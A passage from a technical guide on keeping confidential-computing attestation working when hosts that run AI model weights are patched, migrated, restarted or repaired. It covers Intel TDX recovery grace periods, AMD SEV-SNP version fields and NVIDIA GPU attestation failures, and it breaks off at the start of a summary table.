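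Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* requires the operator to register a machine with Intel again after a recovery that affects platform firmware other than the TDX module. Registration leads to a new certificate, without which a correctly patched machine may be unable to prove that it has the patch.

Some processors eventually can't be brought up to date, because Intel stops giving a product any positive status in the newest data once its servicing lifetime ends. General updates can end earlier, after which Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee. A model owner who rents machines for several years should ask the operator when general updates end and when servicing ends.

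### A seven-month allowance that can last 30 days

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, applies each recovery as soon as Intel publishes it. Cloud providers need longer to patch their fleets, so a status other than `UpToDate` is relatively common after a recovery, according to Intel. Intel publishes sample policies for owners who want to accept an older patch level for a limited time.

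One sample allows seven months. It defines two conditions, `tcb_level_is_up2date` and `within_tcb_ttl`. The first is true for any of the four fully patched statuses. The second is true if the date of the machine's patch level, plus seven months, is still in the future. The policy then ends with two rules that have the same name:

```
policy_matched { tcb_level_is_up2date }
policy_matched { within_tcb_ttl }
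```

A machine passes if either condition holds, because rules with the same name are alternatives in Rego, the language of these policies. A comment above these rules wrongly says that both conditions must be true. Intel's description of the sample correctly says that the policy fails only when the machine is out of date and its allowance has run out.

Suppose the speech company's server has the TCB-R 20 patches and its patch level is dated 12 August 2025. The allowance ends on 12 March 2026. Intel publishes TCB-R 21 on 10 February, and the server's status changes to `OutOfDate`. The table shows what happens under the code and under the comment.

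| Date of check | Status | Within seven months? | Code: either condition | Comment: both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | `UpToDate` | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| 20 February 2026 | `OutOfDate` | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| 20 March 2026 | `OutOfDate` | No | Fail | Fail |
| 20 March 2026, if Intel had published nothing new | `UpToDate` | No | Pass | Fail |

An administrator who changed the code to match the comment would therefore remove the grace period. The new policy would also reject fully patched servers whenever Intel went seven months without a recovery.

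In the example, the company has only 30 days to patch, from 10 February to 12 March. The seven months run from the date of the server's existing patch level, so most of that time has passed before Intel announces the flaw. A server with a patch level dated 13 May 2025, the date of TCB-R 19, would have had about four months after TCB-R 20. If more than seven months separated two recoveries, an affected server would get no grace period. Where a recovery requires no changes to a platform, Intel certifies the existing level again under the new date, which restarts the seven months.

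A company that wants a fixed grace period can use another of Intel's samples, which sets a minimum patch-level date. The company would leave the minimum at 12 August 2025 when TCB-R 21 came out and raise it to 10 February 2026 on the day the grace period ended. Another weakness of the seven-month sample is that its second rule ignores the status, so anyone who uses that sample should add a list of acceptable statuses to the rule.

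Intel also provides samples that allow or forbid particular security advisories. These help when an owner can tolerate one flaw but not another, though they rely on a complete list of advisories. Intel reported that its verification library could omit advisories about the TDX module during TCB-R 18 and TCB-R 20, although the status and date remained correct. A policy that forbids an omitted advisory would then pass a machine to which that advisory applies. Intel fixed the problem in version 1.24 of its attestation software, released in late 2025. Even with the fix, it is safer to check advisories in addition to the status and date than to rely on advisories alone.

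### Delaying the collateral

An owner who runs their own verifier can create a grace period by continuing to use old patch-level data. Guidance from Intel in August 2023 sets out the procedure:

1. Download the existing data again on the day before the new data becomes available.
2. Patch the machines.
3. Fetch new certificates for them.
4. Load the new patch-level data, which ends the grace period.

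The delay can last only until the old data expires, commonly 30 days after issue. Intel's current guide also gives 30 days, counted from the time of download.

However, another figure in the 2023 guidance is out of date. It says that new collateral becomes available by default six to eight weeks after public disclosure. Intel has since extended the interval to 12 months, according to a forum moderator, Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. A verifier can get the new data immediately by setting a parameter called `update` to "early". If it omits the parameter, it gets "standard" data, which arrives a year later:

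| Recovery | Available with "early" | Available by default |
|---|---|---|
| TCB-R 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| TCB-R 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| TCB-R 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

In December 2026, a verifier with default settings still evaluates machines against TCB-R 20. Since February 2026, Intel Trust Authority has rated a server out of date if it has those patches but runs a TDX module from before TCB-R 21. A self-hosted verifier with default settings will rate the same server up to date until February 2027, so the verifier's owner may have allowed an extra year for the update without knowing it.

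On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed high-severity flaws in some TDX modules that could allow privilege escalation or information disclosure. If the recovery for those flaws follows the same schedule, a verifier with default settings won't require the fix until about August 2027.

For a valuable model, the verifier should request "early" data and the policy should set the grace period. An owner who needs something between "early" and "standard" can request a particular recovery by number, using the parameter `tcbEvaluationDataNumber`. For example, if a second recovery comes out while a company is still installing the first, "early" data would require the second and "standard" data would require neither, but the company can request the first.

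Delaying the collateral also affects every workload that uses the same cache, so a speech model and a flagship model would get the same grace period. Only the party that controls the cache can impose the delay. The delay must not extend to revocation lists. After researchers extracted a signing key in the TEE.fail attack, Intel warned that a verification tool with an old cached list would continue to accept forged evidence. Intel's procedure holds back only patch-level data and the identities of Intel's own enclaves, so the operator can keep the revocation lists current.

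The 30-day limit can also cause an outage even when there is no new flaw. If the cache stops refreshing, its data expires and every Intel machine that depends on it can fail at about the same time. Scott_R_Intel announced that Intel would retire versions 2 and 3 of its collateral interface on 30 April 2026. A cache that still used version 3 and made its last download that day would have held valid data only until 30 May. Intel's library lets the caller accept expired collateral, and operators may be tempted to allow this during such an outage. If that setting stays on afterward, the verifier may keep accepting patch data even when it is a year old.

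### AMD's version fields and signing keys

AMD SEV-SNP evidence contains four records of the platform's patch level. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, explains what each is for:

| Field | What it records | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| `CURRENT_TCB` | The firmware running now | For information, since the operator may still roll it back |
| `COMMITTED_TCB` | The oldest version the platform can return to | Compare it with the required minimum |
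| `REPORTED_TCB` | The version the host has chosen to report | Find the right certificate |
| `LAUNCH_TCB` | The version running when the VM started | Decide whether the VM should restart after a serious flaw |

The reported version can't be higher than the committed version, which can't be higher than the current one. Each of the three includes separate numbers for the security processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. The policy should set a minimum for each number, because new microcode doesn't make up for old firmware.

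These fields contain version numbers but no status like Intel's `OutOfDate`, so the owner has to follow AMD's security bulletins and raise the minimum versions by hand. Otherwise, an unpatched AMD machine can keep passing attestation indefinitely.

A firmware update can also change the key that signs the evidence. The processor derives this key, called the VCEK, from a secret unique to the chip and the reported version numbers. Raising the reported SEV-SNP firmware version from 23 to 24 therefore produces a different key, which needs a new certificate from AMD. If the host keeps supplying the old certificate, signature checks will fail even though the update made the machine more secure.

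According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, a request for the certificate needs only the chip's identifier and the version numbers. The operator can therefore fetch the new certificate in advance and switch to it when the reported version changes.

The reported version can also stay behind after an update. A Red Hat bug report shows a server running SEV-SNP firmware 24 but reporting 23. AMD's bulletin for one flaw required firmware 24 and newer microcode than the server had, so the fix was incomplete. Even with the right microcode, a policy that checked the reported firmware version would still have rejected the server. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the command `SNP_COMMIT` raises the reported version to match the installed firmware and prevents a return to the earlier version. An operator should test new firmware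 before using it.

### GPU drivers and firmware

A GPU driver update changes RTMR2, because the driver is on the guest's measured disk, and also changes the driver version in the GPU's report. The verifier then needs NVIDIA's manifest (the signed list of expected measurements) for the new version, and the policy needs a new entry.

The new driver may also require newer firmware and a newer verifier. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) pair driver 580.65.06 with CUDA toolkit 13.0. For a single H100 GPU in confidential mode, NVIDIA requires VBIOS 96.00.D9 or later and local GPU verifier 2.5.0 or later. These requirements suggest updating the verifier first, then the card's firmware and then the guest image. Before starting, the operator should confirm that NVIDIA supports the old driver with the new firmware, because servers will run that combination for part of the rollout.

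The same release does not support CUDA's usual compatibility between different driver and toolkit versions when confidential computing is on. A new inference container may therefore need a new driver even if only a library in the container has changed. Teams that normally update containers and drivers on separate schedules will have to coordinate the updates.

NVIDIA can also cause an unchanged GPU to fail attestation by revoking the certificate behind its driver or VBIOS manifest. GPUs with that version then fail the next check even though their measurements still match. A certificate on hold has the same effect if the policy treats holds as failures. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* includes the manifest's status in its list of supported combinations, so operators should check it before choosing a version and periodically afterward. If a hold affects a version in use, the owner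 could accept that version until a fixed date while replacing it, but should not do the same if the manifest is revoked.

Going back to earlier firmware may be impossible. NVIDIA does not support downgrading its firmware for Hopper systems, which include the H100, from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the new firmware causes problems with a model, the operator has to wait for a newer release or move the model to a machine that still has the old firmware. It is therefore wise to update a few GPUs and run the model on them for several days before updating the rest.

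### Firmware updates under a running VM

Until recently, replacing the TDX module meant rebooting the host. In June 2026, the pull request *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1* (2026) contained support for replacing the module while confidential VMs keep running. The KVM Forum talk *Supporting SEV firmware hotload in KVM* (2025) explained that AMD's firmware also allows live updates. Linux support for those updates was still a proposal in April 2026.

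The evidence then contains both an old version and a new one:

| Part of the evidence | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Version at launch | `TEE_TCB_SVN` stays the same | `LAUNCH_TCB` stays the same |
| Version now running | `TEE_TCB_SVN_2` changes | `CURRENT_TCB` changes |
| Launch measurement | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* treats any other visible effect on a running VM as a bug in the module. On AMD, the operator can roll back new firmware until they commit it, as Andersen (2026) explains in *Implement SNP firmware live update*. Until then, the committed version, which Powell recommends checking against known flaws, stays at the old number. An AMD server can therefore run fixed firmware for days and still fail a policy that requires the fix.

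The owner has to decide whether a VM that started on flawed firmware may keep running after a live update. Intel's verification library has a TDX result, `TD_RELAUNCH_ADVISED`, whose name suggests it covers this situation. If the flaw could have let the host tamper with the VM or read its memory, the owner should restart the VM and release the key to the new one, though a restart can't recover anything the host has already copied. If the flaw only let the host crash the VM, a live update is enough.

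Live updates to the TDX module carry some risks of their own:

- Gao (2026), in *Runtime TDX module update support*, explains that all confidential VMs on the host pause during the update. If the update fails, for instance because the operator chose an incompatible module, the host loses every one of them and has to reboot.
- An update while the host is building a new VM can corrupt that VM's measurement, which Reshetova (2025) confirmed was an unfixed limitation. Gao's version returns an error when the two collide, so the operator has to try again.
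- The new module doesn't survive a reboot. The BIOS loads its own copy, which may be older, so a host that passed after a live update can fail after its next restart. The operator should update the BIOS copy too, or load the new module before starting any VMs.

A policy that lists exact module versions will also reject a live update that the owner hasn't approved. This protects an owner who wants to examine each module before trusting it, but the operator has to give notice before updating. Otherwise, a routine security update would stop every model on the host at its next check.

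### A safe order for changes

For any planned change, the policy should accept the new state before the first machine reports it, and continue to accept the old state until the last machine has stopped. The speech company would work in this order:

1. Build the new guest image and freeze it.
2. Calculate its reference values, and check them against a test machine.
3. Sign a policy revision that accepts both the old and new states.
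4. Update the machines in batches, checking each batch before starting the next.
5. Sign another revision that removes the old state.

The obvious way to do step 3 is to add each new value to the list for its field. But if the kernel, the runtime policy and the GPU driver all change, two values in each of three fields allow eight combinations. The company has tested only two of them. It is safer to approve complete sets:

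```
POLICY speech-model, revision 9

Accept only ONE of these complete sets:

  OLD   RTMR2 = d4a9   MRCONFIGID = 2f96   driver = D32
        expires 12 March

  NEW   RTMR2 = 71fc   MRCONFIGID = 9be3   driver = D33
```

Revision 10 should remove the old set as soon as the rollout finishes. The expiry date is a backstop because people forget this step, and forgetting it leaves the old image open to the "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

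Each step has its own typical failure:

| Step | Mistake | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The image still installs updates automatically | A server changes its own kernel and fails after its next restart |
| Calculate | The company covers only one of its two machine sizes | Servers of the other size can't load the model |
| Approve | New machines start before revision 9 is in force | The broker refuses them the key |
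| Roll out | The operator doesn't register an Intel machine again, or supplies an old AMD certificate | A correctly patched machine fails |
| Remove, too early | Some servers still run the old image | They fail at their next check, within 15 minutes |
| Remove, too late | The old image had a security flaw | An attacker can start it and obtain the key |

Automatic guest updates cause particularly confusing failures because the failures come late. An update service may install a new kernel on the disk overnight, but the running guest still uses the old one, so its boot measurements don't change and its checks continue to pass. The checks fail only after the server restarts, perhaps weeks later, when nobody connects the failure with the update. If the service updated the whole fleet, a power cut could leave every server unable to reload the model. The dm-verity protection in the company's sample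 policy prevents this. An owner without that protection should turn off automatic updates and include security fixes in the next image.

The cloud provider can cause the same problem by changing the virtual firmware it supplies to guests. The next VM to start will have a new launch measurement, and slides from KVM Forum (2024) warn that guests may break as a result. According to the slides, the provider sometimes can't explain the change because it fixes a flaw that is still confidential. The owner then has to approve a measurement without knowing what changed, or keep new VMs from starting. The slides propose letting tenants supply their own firmware, so that the owner would control when it changes. Where a provider doesn't offer this, the owner should ask for the new measurements before the provider deploys the firmware.

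### Patching 200 machines

Suppose the speech company grows to 200 servers and a recovery requires a new BIOS on all of them. The operator patches ten at a time, and each batch takes 45 minutes, including the time to restart, attest again and load the model.

`200 machines ÷ 10 per batch = 20 batches`

`20 batches × 45 minutes = 900 minutes = 15 hours`

The work takes about 2 percent of a 30-day (720-hour) grace period. Even if ten machines fail and need another batch, the total is 15 hours and 45 minutes. If the operator may work only during an eight-hour window each night, ten batches fit into each window and the job takes two nights.

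Most of the grace period therefore goes to other steps, such as waiting for the server manufacturer to release a BIOS and then testing it. If the BIOS arrived on day 20 and testing took a week, the company would have 72 hours left for a 15-hour job. It would miss the deadline if the BIOS arrived later than about day 22.

Without a grace period, all 200 servers would fail soon after Intel published the recovery. If the BIOS were ready at that moment, the first ten servers would return after 45 minutes and the last ten after 15 hours, an average outage of almost 8 hours per server.

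| Policy | Time out of service, all machines | Time in service with the known flaw, all machines |
|---|---|---|
| No grace period | 1,575 machine-hours | None |
| Grace period, with patching started at once | 150 machine-hours | 1,425 machine-hours |
| Grace period, with patching started after 27 days | 150 machine-hours | 131,025 machine-hours |

If the operator starts patching at once under a grace period, the owner avoids 1,425 machine-hours of downtime but accepts 1,425 machine-hours of exposure. Many owners would accept that. If the operator waits 27 days to start, the exposure is about 92 times as large and no more downtime is avoided. An owner who grants a grace period should therefore also set a deadline for the operator to start patching.

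### Strict or tolerant

The argument for a strict policy is unusually strong in confidential computing because the protection is supposed to work against the administrator too. In most systems, a grace period gives a well-meaning administrator time to install a patch before outsiders exploit the flaw. But a dishonest operator could read the public advisory, leave the machine unpatched, and use the flaw to extract the weights while attestation still passed.

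One argument for tolerance is that a recovery can make a whole fleet fail at once, before the operator can respond. An owner whose service has just stopped may loosen the policy in a hurry, and an emergency exception can easily become permanent. Vendors also make mistakes. According to Scott_R_Intel, in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel's data for that recovery at first required a BIOS update for the best result on some machines where microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Owners who insisted on the best result would have rejected machines that already had a sufficient fix.

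The two sides disagree mostly about how much the owner trusts the operator. A company that rents from a large cloud provider under a contract with patching deadlines can reasonably give the operator some time to patch, but a company whose model runs on strangers' machines has little reason to.

How long the owner tolerates unpatched machines should also depend on the severity of the flaw. If a published attack lets the host read a VM's memory, the weights are at risk until the patch is applied, and the owner should accept the downtime. A flaw that only lets the host crash the VM adds little risk, since the operator can already turn off the machine.

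Owners can also be stricter about releasing keys than about renewing leases. A running server already has the weights in memory, so stopping it interrupts service and can't undo an earlier theft. But releasing the key to another unpatched machine creates a new opportunity for theft. The speech company could require the new patch level for key releases from the seventh day after a recovery and for lease renewals from the thirtieth. For a flaw that exposes memory, it would require the new level for both immediately.

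## Moving, restarting and repairing machines

The speech-recognition server can lose valid attestation even if nobody patches it. Cloud providers take hosts down for maintenance, schedulers move workloads between machines, and manufacturers repair GPUs. Some of these events wipe the server's memory, so it has to pass a new check before the model can run again. But live migration can leave the model running on a processor that the owner has never checked.

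### Stopping a server or moving it live

When a provider stops a confidential VM and starts it on another host, the processor discards the old memory keys. The decrypted weights are lost, and so is the private key that the guest generated when it loaded the model. The new VM must repeat the loading sequence, so the broker receives evidence from the new host before it releases anything.

The new host may fail attestation even though the old one passed, because its TDX module is older or its GPU has a VBIOS version that the company's policy doesn't list. A stop that should have taken minutes then lasts until the provider finds a compliant host or the owner approves the new host's state.

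Live migration copies a running VM to another host and pauses it only briefly, typically for much less than a second according to Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events*. For an ordinary VM, the host's software reads the memory and sends it. It can't do that for a confidential VM, so trusted firmware has to encrypt the memory before it is sent, and a trusted component has to approve the destination. Because the weights and the guest's keys arrive intact, the server doesn't need to contact the broker, and the move doesn't trigger a new check.

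### How the processors authorize a live migration

Intel TDX relies on a migration VM, a separate confidential VM that approves each move. Swidowski and colleagues describe the process:

1. The source host attaches a migration VM to the guest while building the guest, before the launch measurement is final. The destination host runs a migration VM of its own.
2. The migration VMs examine the attestation evidence and the TDX modules' capabilities on both machines. They compare these with a migration policy, which covers the guest's attributes, the permitted version numbers and the migration protocol.
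3. If both machines comply, the migration VMs exchange encryption keys that the TDX modules have generated.
4. The source's TDX module encrypts the guest's memory while the guest keeps running. The two hosts carry the encrypted data, but they can't read it or alter it undetected.
5. The source's module pauses the guest and sends the rest of its state. The guest resumes on the destination, sometimes before the last of its memory has arrived, and the source copy can't run again.

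The evidence from a TDX guest includes a hash that identifies any attached migration VM, so an owner can check which VM is able to move the guest.

On AMD processors, the guest's owner sets a policy that governs migration. Enclaive's *VM Migration* describes SEV-SNP as more flexible than AMD's earlier versions. SEV-SNP delegates the migration decision to a migration agent, which is another confidential VM on the same host. The guest policy determines whether the host may attach an agent. If the policy allows this, the guest's evidence contains the agent's identifier, and the owner can ask the agent for its own evidence.

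With the older AMD SEV, the hypervisor cannot read the guest's memory or processor state, so it needs help from inside the guest. IBM Research described modified guest firmware that acts as a trusted agent to provide this help.

### What the old verdict is worth after a move

A token issued before a live migration still has a valid signature and may not have expired, but it describes a processor that no longer runs the model. The guest keeps its launch measurement, boot registers and private key, but the patch level, certificates and chip identity are now those of the new host.

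For example, the speech company checks its server at 9:00, and at 9:01 the provider moves it to a host with an outdated TDX module. The migration policy allows that module, but the company's policy doesn't. The next check starts at 9:15, and the server is down at 9:17:10. Until then, the company relies on the migration policy, which the cloud provider may have written.

A TDX guest takes no part in the move and doesn't detect it, so it can't shorten this period by requesting an early check. The broker can at least record the processor's identity at every check. If the identity changes without a restart, the server has moved, and the owner can ask the provider why.

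### The Google and Intel review of TDX 1.5

Live migration also makes the trusted firmware larger. Version 1.5 of the TDX module has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, and live migration is one of its main new features. Google and Intel spent five months of 2025 reviewing version 1.5. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) lists five vulnerabilities from the review, along with 35 other weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

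The most serious vulnerability, rated 7.9 out of 10, let a compromised destination host read all of a migrating guest's memory by switching the guest into debug mode while the TDX module was importing it. The module checked each attribute as it arrived but didn't prevent another operation from changing the attributes before the import finished. The other four vulnerabilities could leak the TDX module's own memory.

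The owner's checks would not have prevented this attack. In the scenario Swidowski and colleagues describe, the guest had passed attestation on an honest host and had a trustworthy migration VM attached to it. The attacker needed only one compromised host, which could act as both source and destination. Any guest that permitted migration was therefore at risk, even if its provider never intended to move it.

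Intel fixed the flaw by adding an internal state that blocks the ordinary way of building a guest once an import has begun. It sent the corrected modules to customers between September and December 2025, before the public disclosure in February 2026. TCB-R 21 requires these modules. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the vulnerabilities against its customers.

The review did not cover Intel's migration VM, which decides whether a destination is acceptable, because the reviewers didn't consider it ready. Intel and Microsoft listed six vulnerabilities in an earlier joint review of TDX 1.5, so the module's code has needed repeated correction.

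Swidowski and colleagues advised customers to confirm in the attestation report that migration was off until the fix was fully deployed, and to keep reviewing their migration policy afterward. For a model on a GPU, leaving migration off permanently is simpler, because the process above moves only the guest's memory and state, not the GPU's memory, where most of the model is. The speech company's sample policy has no rule about migration, so it should add `migratable = false`. If the verifier's token lacks this field, the broker can read the flag from the quote. On AMD, the equivalent rule requires a guest policy that forbids a migration agent.

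### Host maintenance on Google Cloud

Google Cloud stops nearly all confidential VMs during host maintenance and, by default, restarts them afterward. The warning depends on the machine:

| Google Cloud machine | During maintenance | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX without a GPU (C3) | Stops and restarts | 7 days |
| AMD SEV-SNP without a GPU (N2D) | Stops and restarts | 1 hour |
| Most machines with GPUs | Stops, with restart optional | 60 minutes |
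| A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra machines with GPUs | Stops, with restart optional | 10 minutes |
| Older AMD SEV (N2D) | Can migrate live | Shortly before the move |

Live migration is available only with AMD SEV, which lacks SEV-SNP's protection against a host that tampers with memory. Google Cloud's documentation is inconsistent about which machines qualify. Its live migration guide and one version of its maintenance page list both N2D and C3D machines, but another version of the maintenance page lists only N2D machines with AMD Milan processors. Google Cloud announced that Kubernetes nodes using AMD SEV on N2D machines migrate live by default, so their owners may have the feature without having asked for it.

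These notice periods apply to scheduled maintenance, but emergency maintenance may come with less notice or none. The guest can detect a planned stop by reading a metadata value, which changes from `NONE` to `TERMINATE_ON_HOST_MAINTENANCE`. The provider supplies that value, so it is useful for planning but not as evidence.

An hour's notice is usually enough to prepare a replacement server. If the speech company needs 20 minutes to get one ready, as CENSUS did, the replacement can start work 40 minutes before the old server stops. With ten minutes' notice, the company would have no server for ten minutes unless it kept a spare running.

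With automatic restart, the broker will also receive key requests that nobody at the company initiated. These requests will wait if the key service is offline. Google lets customers simulate a maintenance event, which is a good way to find such problems before a real one.

Google customers who rent whole physical servers, called sole-tenant nodes, can choose a four-hour window for maintenance. They can also choose whether a VM restarts on the same node or a different one. Restarting on the same node makes attestation easier, because the company already knows that hardware and only has to account for what the maintenance changed.

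### Host maintenance on Azure and elsewhere

Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs* lists live migration as unsupported, but Microsoft then demonstrated it for confidential VMs with Intel TDX at its 2026 Build conference. Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots* describes a check of the target host, an authenticated key exchange and a one-way switch to the new machine, steps that resemble Intel's design.

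It is less clear when customers could use the feature. In *Intel Israel and Microsoft Remove a Key Limitation in Secured Cloud*, Schwiger (2026) reported on 16 June that Microsoft was rolling it out on the DCesv6, DCedsv6, ECesv6 and ECedsv6 series of machines. A week later, the program of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still described it as something to "look ahead to". Microsoft has also listed the feature as unsupported in its documentation for TDX machines. An owner should ask Microsoft about the exact series in use and check the `migratable` flag whatever the answer.

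None of those four series includes a GPU. Azure's confidential machines with H100 GPUs use AMD SEV-SNP, so the Intel feature doesn't apply to them. Azure can also avoid restarts through memory-preserving maintenance, which pauses a VM and keeps its memory in place while the host updates. Microsoft excludes its N series, which contains the GPU machines, from that method. Microsoft also lists neither live migration nor memory-preserving updates for the ECasv6 series, which has AMD processors and no GPU. Owners of these machines should plan for restarts.

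Before deploying a model on AWS or any other cloud, the owner should have the provider state in writing whether confidential VMs stop or move during maintenance, how much notice it gives, and whether a restarted VM returns to the same hardware.

### Kubernetes and autoscaling

Kubernetes doesn't move running containers. It deletes a pod, its unit of one or more containers, and creates a replacement, often on another node. In Confidential Containers, each pod has its own VM, so the replacement has to attest as a new machine.

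Running each pod in its own confidential VM uses more memory, an overhead that Yang and colleagues estimate at about 2 GB per pod. Their system instead lets several pods share one VM. Replacing a pod then leaves the VM's measurements unchanged, so a check of the VM alone wouldn't reveal the replacement. To make it detectable, the system puts a hash of the pod's unique identifier and full specification in the report data that the processor signs. A verifier can then tell a replacement from the original even if both run the same image.

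The same system derives each workload's storage key partly from the identity of the node it runs on. A pod that restarts on another node can't decrypt the files it stored on the old one, so an inference server would have to fetch and decrypt its weights again.

A rescheduled pod can appear healthy even if its GPU has failed attestation. In the preview setup that NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes, the guest attests the GPU before the containers start. If attestation fails, the containers start anyway, but CUDA programs stop with a "system not initialized" error. Kubernetes may then list the pod as running although the model can't load. A readiness test that runs a small calculation on the GPU would keep Kubernetes from sending requests to such a pod.

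In that setup, a node label sets the GPU's confidential-computing mode. When an administrator changes the label, NVIDIA's software resets the GPU without first moving users' workloads off the node. Anyone who can edit node labels can therefore interrupt a running model. The operator should drain the node before changing the label.

Autoscaling increases the number of key releases. If the autoscaler adds 40 servers, the verifier and broker have to handle 40 loads at about the same time, and NVIDIA's verification service may rate-limit the requests. The owner should test a burst of this size in advance. The policy also has to include every machine size the autoscaler may choose.

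The cloud operator usually controls the autoscaler and could start far more servers than the customers need. Each extra server would hold another copy of the weights for an attacker to target. The broker should therefore limit the number of active leases, but leave enough room for replacement servers during maintenance.

### Snapshots and cloned VMs

A disk snapshot captures a VM's disk but not its memory. The backup company Commvault notes that Azure allows only crash-consistent snapshots of confidential VMs, which record the disk as if the power had failed. A VM restored from one has neither the model key nor the old private key, so it must attest again. This holds only if the guest never writes those keys or the decrypted weights to disk, which reviewers should confirm before approving the image.

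Restoring a snapshot can also bring back old software. If the boot measurements cover the disk and the owner has removed the old software's values from the policy, the broker refuses the key. Boot measurements don't detect old versions of writable files outside the measured disk. If the guest recorded the end of its lease in such a file, the restored copy might show the lease as still valid, which is another reason for the broker to keep that record.

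Snapshots are also a poor basis for disaster recovery. According to Commvault, customers who manage their own encryption keys can't restore a confidential VM to a different Azure subscription or region. Microsoft doesn't support Azure Backup or Azure Site Recovery for these machines either. A model owner can instead keep the guest image and the encrypted weights in ordinary storage in a second region and build a new server from them.

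A cloned VM starts from a copy of another VM's disk. It has the same measurements as the original and will pass the same policy, because attestation identifies software and hardware, not a particular server instance. Each clone should generate its own key pair after it boots. If the image contained a private key, all the clones would share it, and the broker couldn't tell which one sent a report. The limit on active leases also applies to clones.

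A host can't clone a running confidential VM by copying its encrypted memory, because the host doesn't have the memory keys. TDX's migration feature exports memory in a form that another machine can use, but Intel designed it so that only one copy of the VM can run at a time.

### When the GPU driver exits

The GPU can lose its protected connection while the confidential VM keeps running. NVIDIA's driver normally clears the GPU's state when no program is using it. In confidential-computing mode, this also destroys the session keys that the driver and the GPU agreed on during setup (NVIDIA, 2025). The GPU cannot start a new session until a reset has wiped it, which protects the previous user's data but also erases the model.

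Persistence mode prevents this. A background program, `nvidia-persistenced`, keeps a reference to the GPU open and otherwise sleeps, so the driver never treats the GPU as idle. If the speech company's inference server crashes with persistence mode on, the driver keeps running and retains its session keys, and the restarted server can load the weights into the GPU again. With persistence mode off, the driver may exit as soon as the server does, and the GPU then needs a reset.

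The server therefore depends on the background program, even though it appears to do nothing. According to Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs*, restarting the program can disrupt the secure connection and force a VM reboot. Operators should exclude the program from any tool that restarts services automatically, for example after a package update.

The GPU's ready state requires similar care. If someone switches it off after attestation, the driver fails to load, and NVIDIA gives a reset of the entire VM as the only remedy. The two commands differ by one character:

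```
nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1     GPU accepts work
nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 0     GPU stops, VM must restart
```

Some servers need planned restarts. NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for Hopper connects eight GPUs to one confidential VM. As of August 2025, NVIDIA did not support changing the encryption keys in that mode while the VM was running. Each encrypted transfer between the processor and a GPU uses up part of a finite supply of counter values. When the supply runs out, transfers fail and the application crashes. Getting new keys requires ending the VM and launching it again, so an operator should schedule restarts before the supply runs out.

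### When a reboot is not enough

Rebooting from inside the guest and stopping the VM from the cloud console can have different effects on the GPU. lripoll96 (2026), in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot on GCP*, documented the difference on a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and an H100:

| Date | Event | GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | Reboot | Failed at index 9 |
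| 1 March 2026 | Fresh start | Passed |
| 2 March 2026 | Automatic reboot | Failed at index 9 |

Further reboots didn't help, but a full stop and start did. Google Cloud recommends the same workaround and says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA.

This fault can cause a long outage if someone switches off the ready state by mistake. The VM then has to reboot, and the GPU may fail attestation afterwards. Recovery scripts on Google Cloud should therefore stop and start the VM instead of rebooting it.

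Both failures produced the same unexpected hash, and the signatures, certificates and version checks all passed. Adding that hash to the policy would mean accepting an unknown firmware state, because lripoll96 could find no explanation of what index 9 measures. A full stop causes some downtime but avoids changing the policy.

### NVIDIA's advisory on repaired memory

A legitimate repair can also change a GPU's measurements. When a channel of a Hopper GPU's high-bandwidth memory develops a fault, NVIDIA can disable the channel by permanently setting fuses in the chip, so the customer doesn't have to return the card. According to NVIDIA, this changes the physical measurements in the GPU's report, and drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognize the new values as valid.

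The advisory's title gives the affected range as 550.0 to 550.90.12, but its list also includes 550.113. It is safer to treat every driver in the series before the fixed version as affected.

Suppose one of the speech company's GPUs runs driver 550.90.12 and has passed every check for months. The operator takes the server down, runs NVIDIA's diagnostics and repairs a memory channel. When the server returns, the driver and VBIOS versions are unchanged, but the verifier reports a measurement mismatch and the broker withholds the key. NVIDIA says in its advisory that this failure is not a security vulnerability, but a dishonest operator could cite the advisory to explain away tampering.

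The company can test this explanation by asking for that GPU's repair record, then installing driver 550.127.05 or later in an approved guest image and attesting again. If the GPU passes, the repair is a credible cause and the server can return to service. If it still fails, the advisory doesn't explain the problem. None of these steps requires the company to ignore the mismatch or release the key to the old configuration.

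The advisory can't explain lripoll96's failures. That machine ran driver 580.126.09, which is newer than the fix, and a stop and start would not have reversed a permanent change to the fuses. Comparisons of this kind can separate the common causes of a mismatch:

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired memory | Driver older than 550.127.05, and a repair record | Update the driver |
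| Google Cloud reboot fault | Only index 9 fails, after a reboot | Stop and start the VM fully |
| Development mode | The GPU is open to debugging | Restart it in production mode |
| Unsupported version | Driver or VBIOS missing from NVIDIA's compatibility list | Install a supported combination |
| Tampering or an unknown fault | The failure survives every other test | Remove the GPU from service |

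For an unexplained failure, NVIDIA advises users to reset the device, reload the driver and attest again. Cloud customers may need the provider's help, because lripoll96 reports that Google doesn't allow a GPU reset from inside the VM. If a GPU in production mode with supported software keeps failing, NVIDIA tells users to stop using the system and find a replacement that passes.

### What each event does to attestation

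The table assumes that the guest keeps the model key and decrypted weights only in protected memory.

| Event | What changes | Does it force a new check? | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
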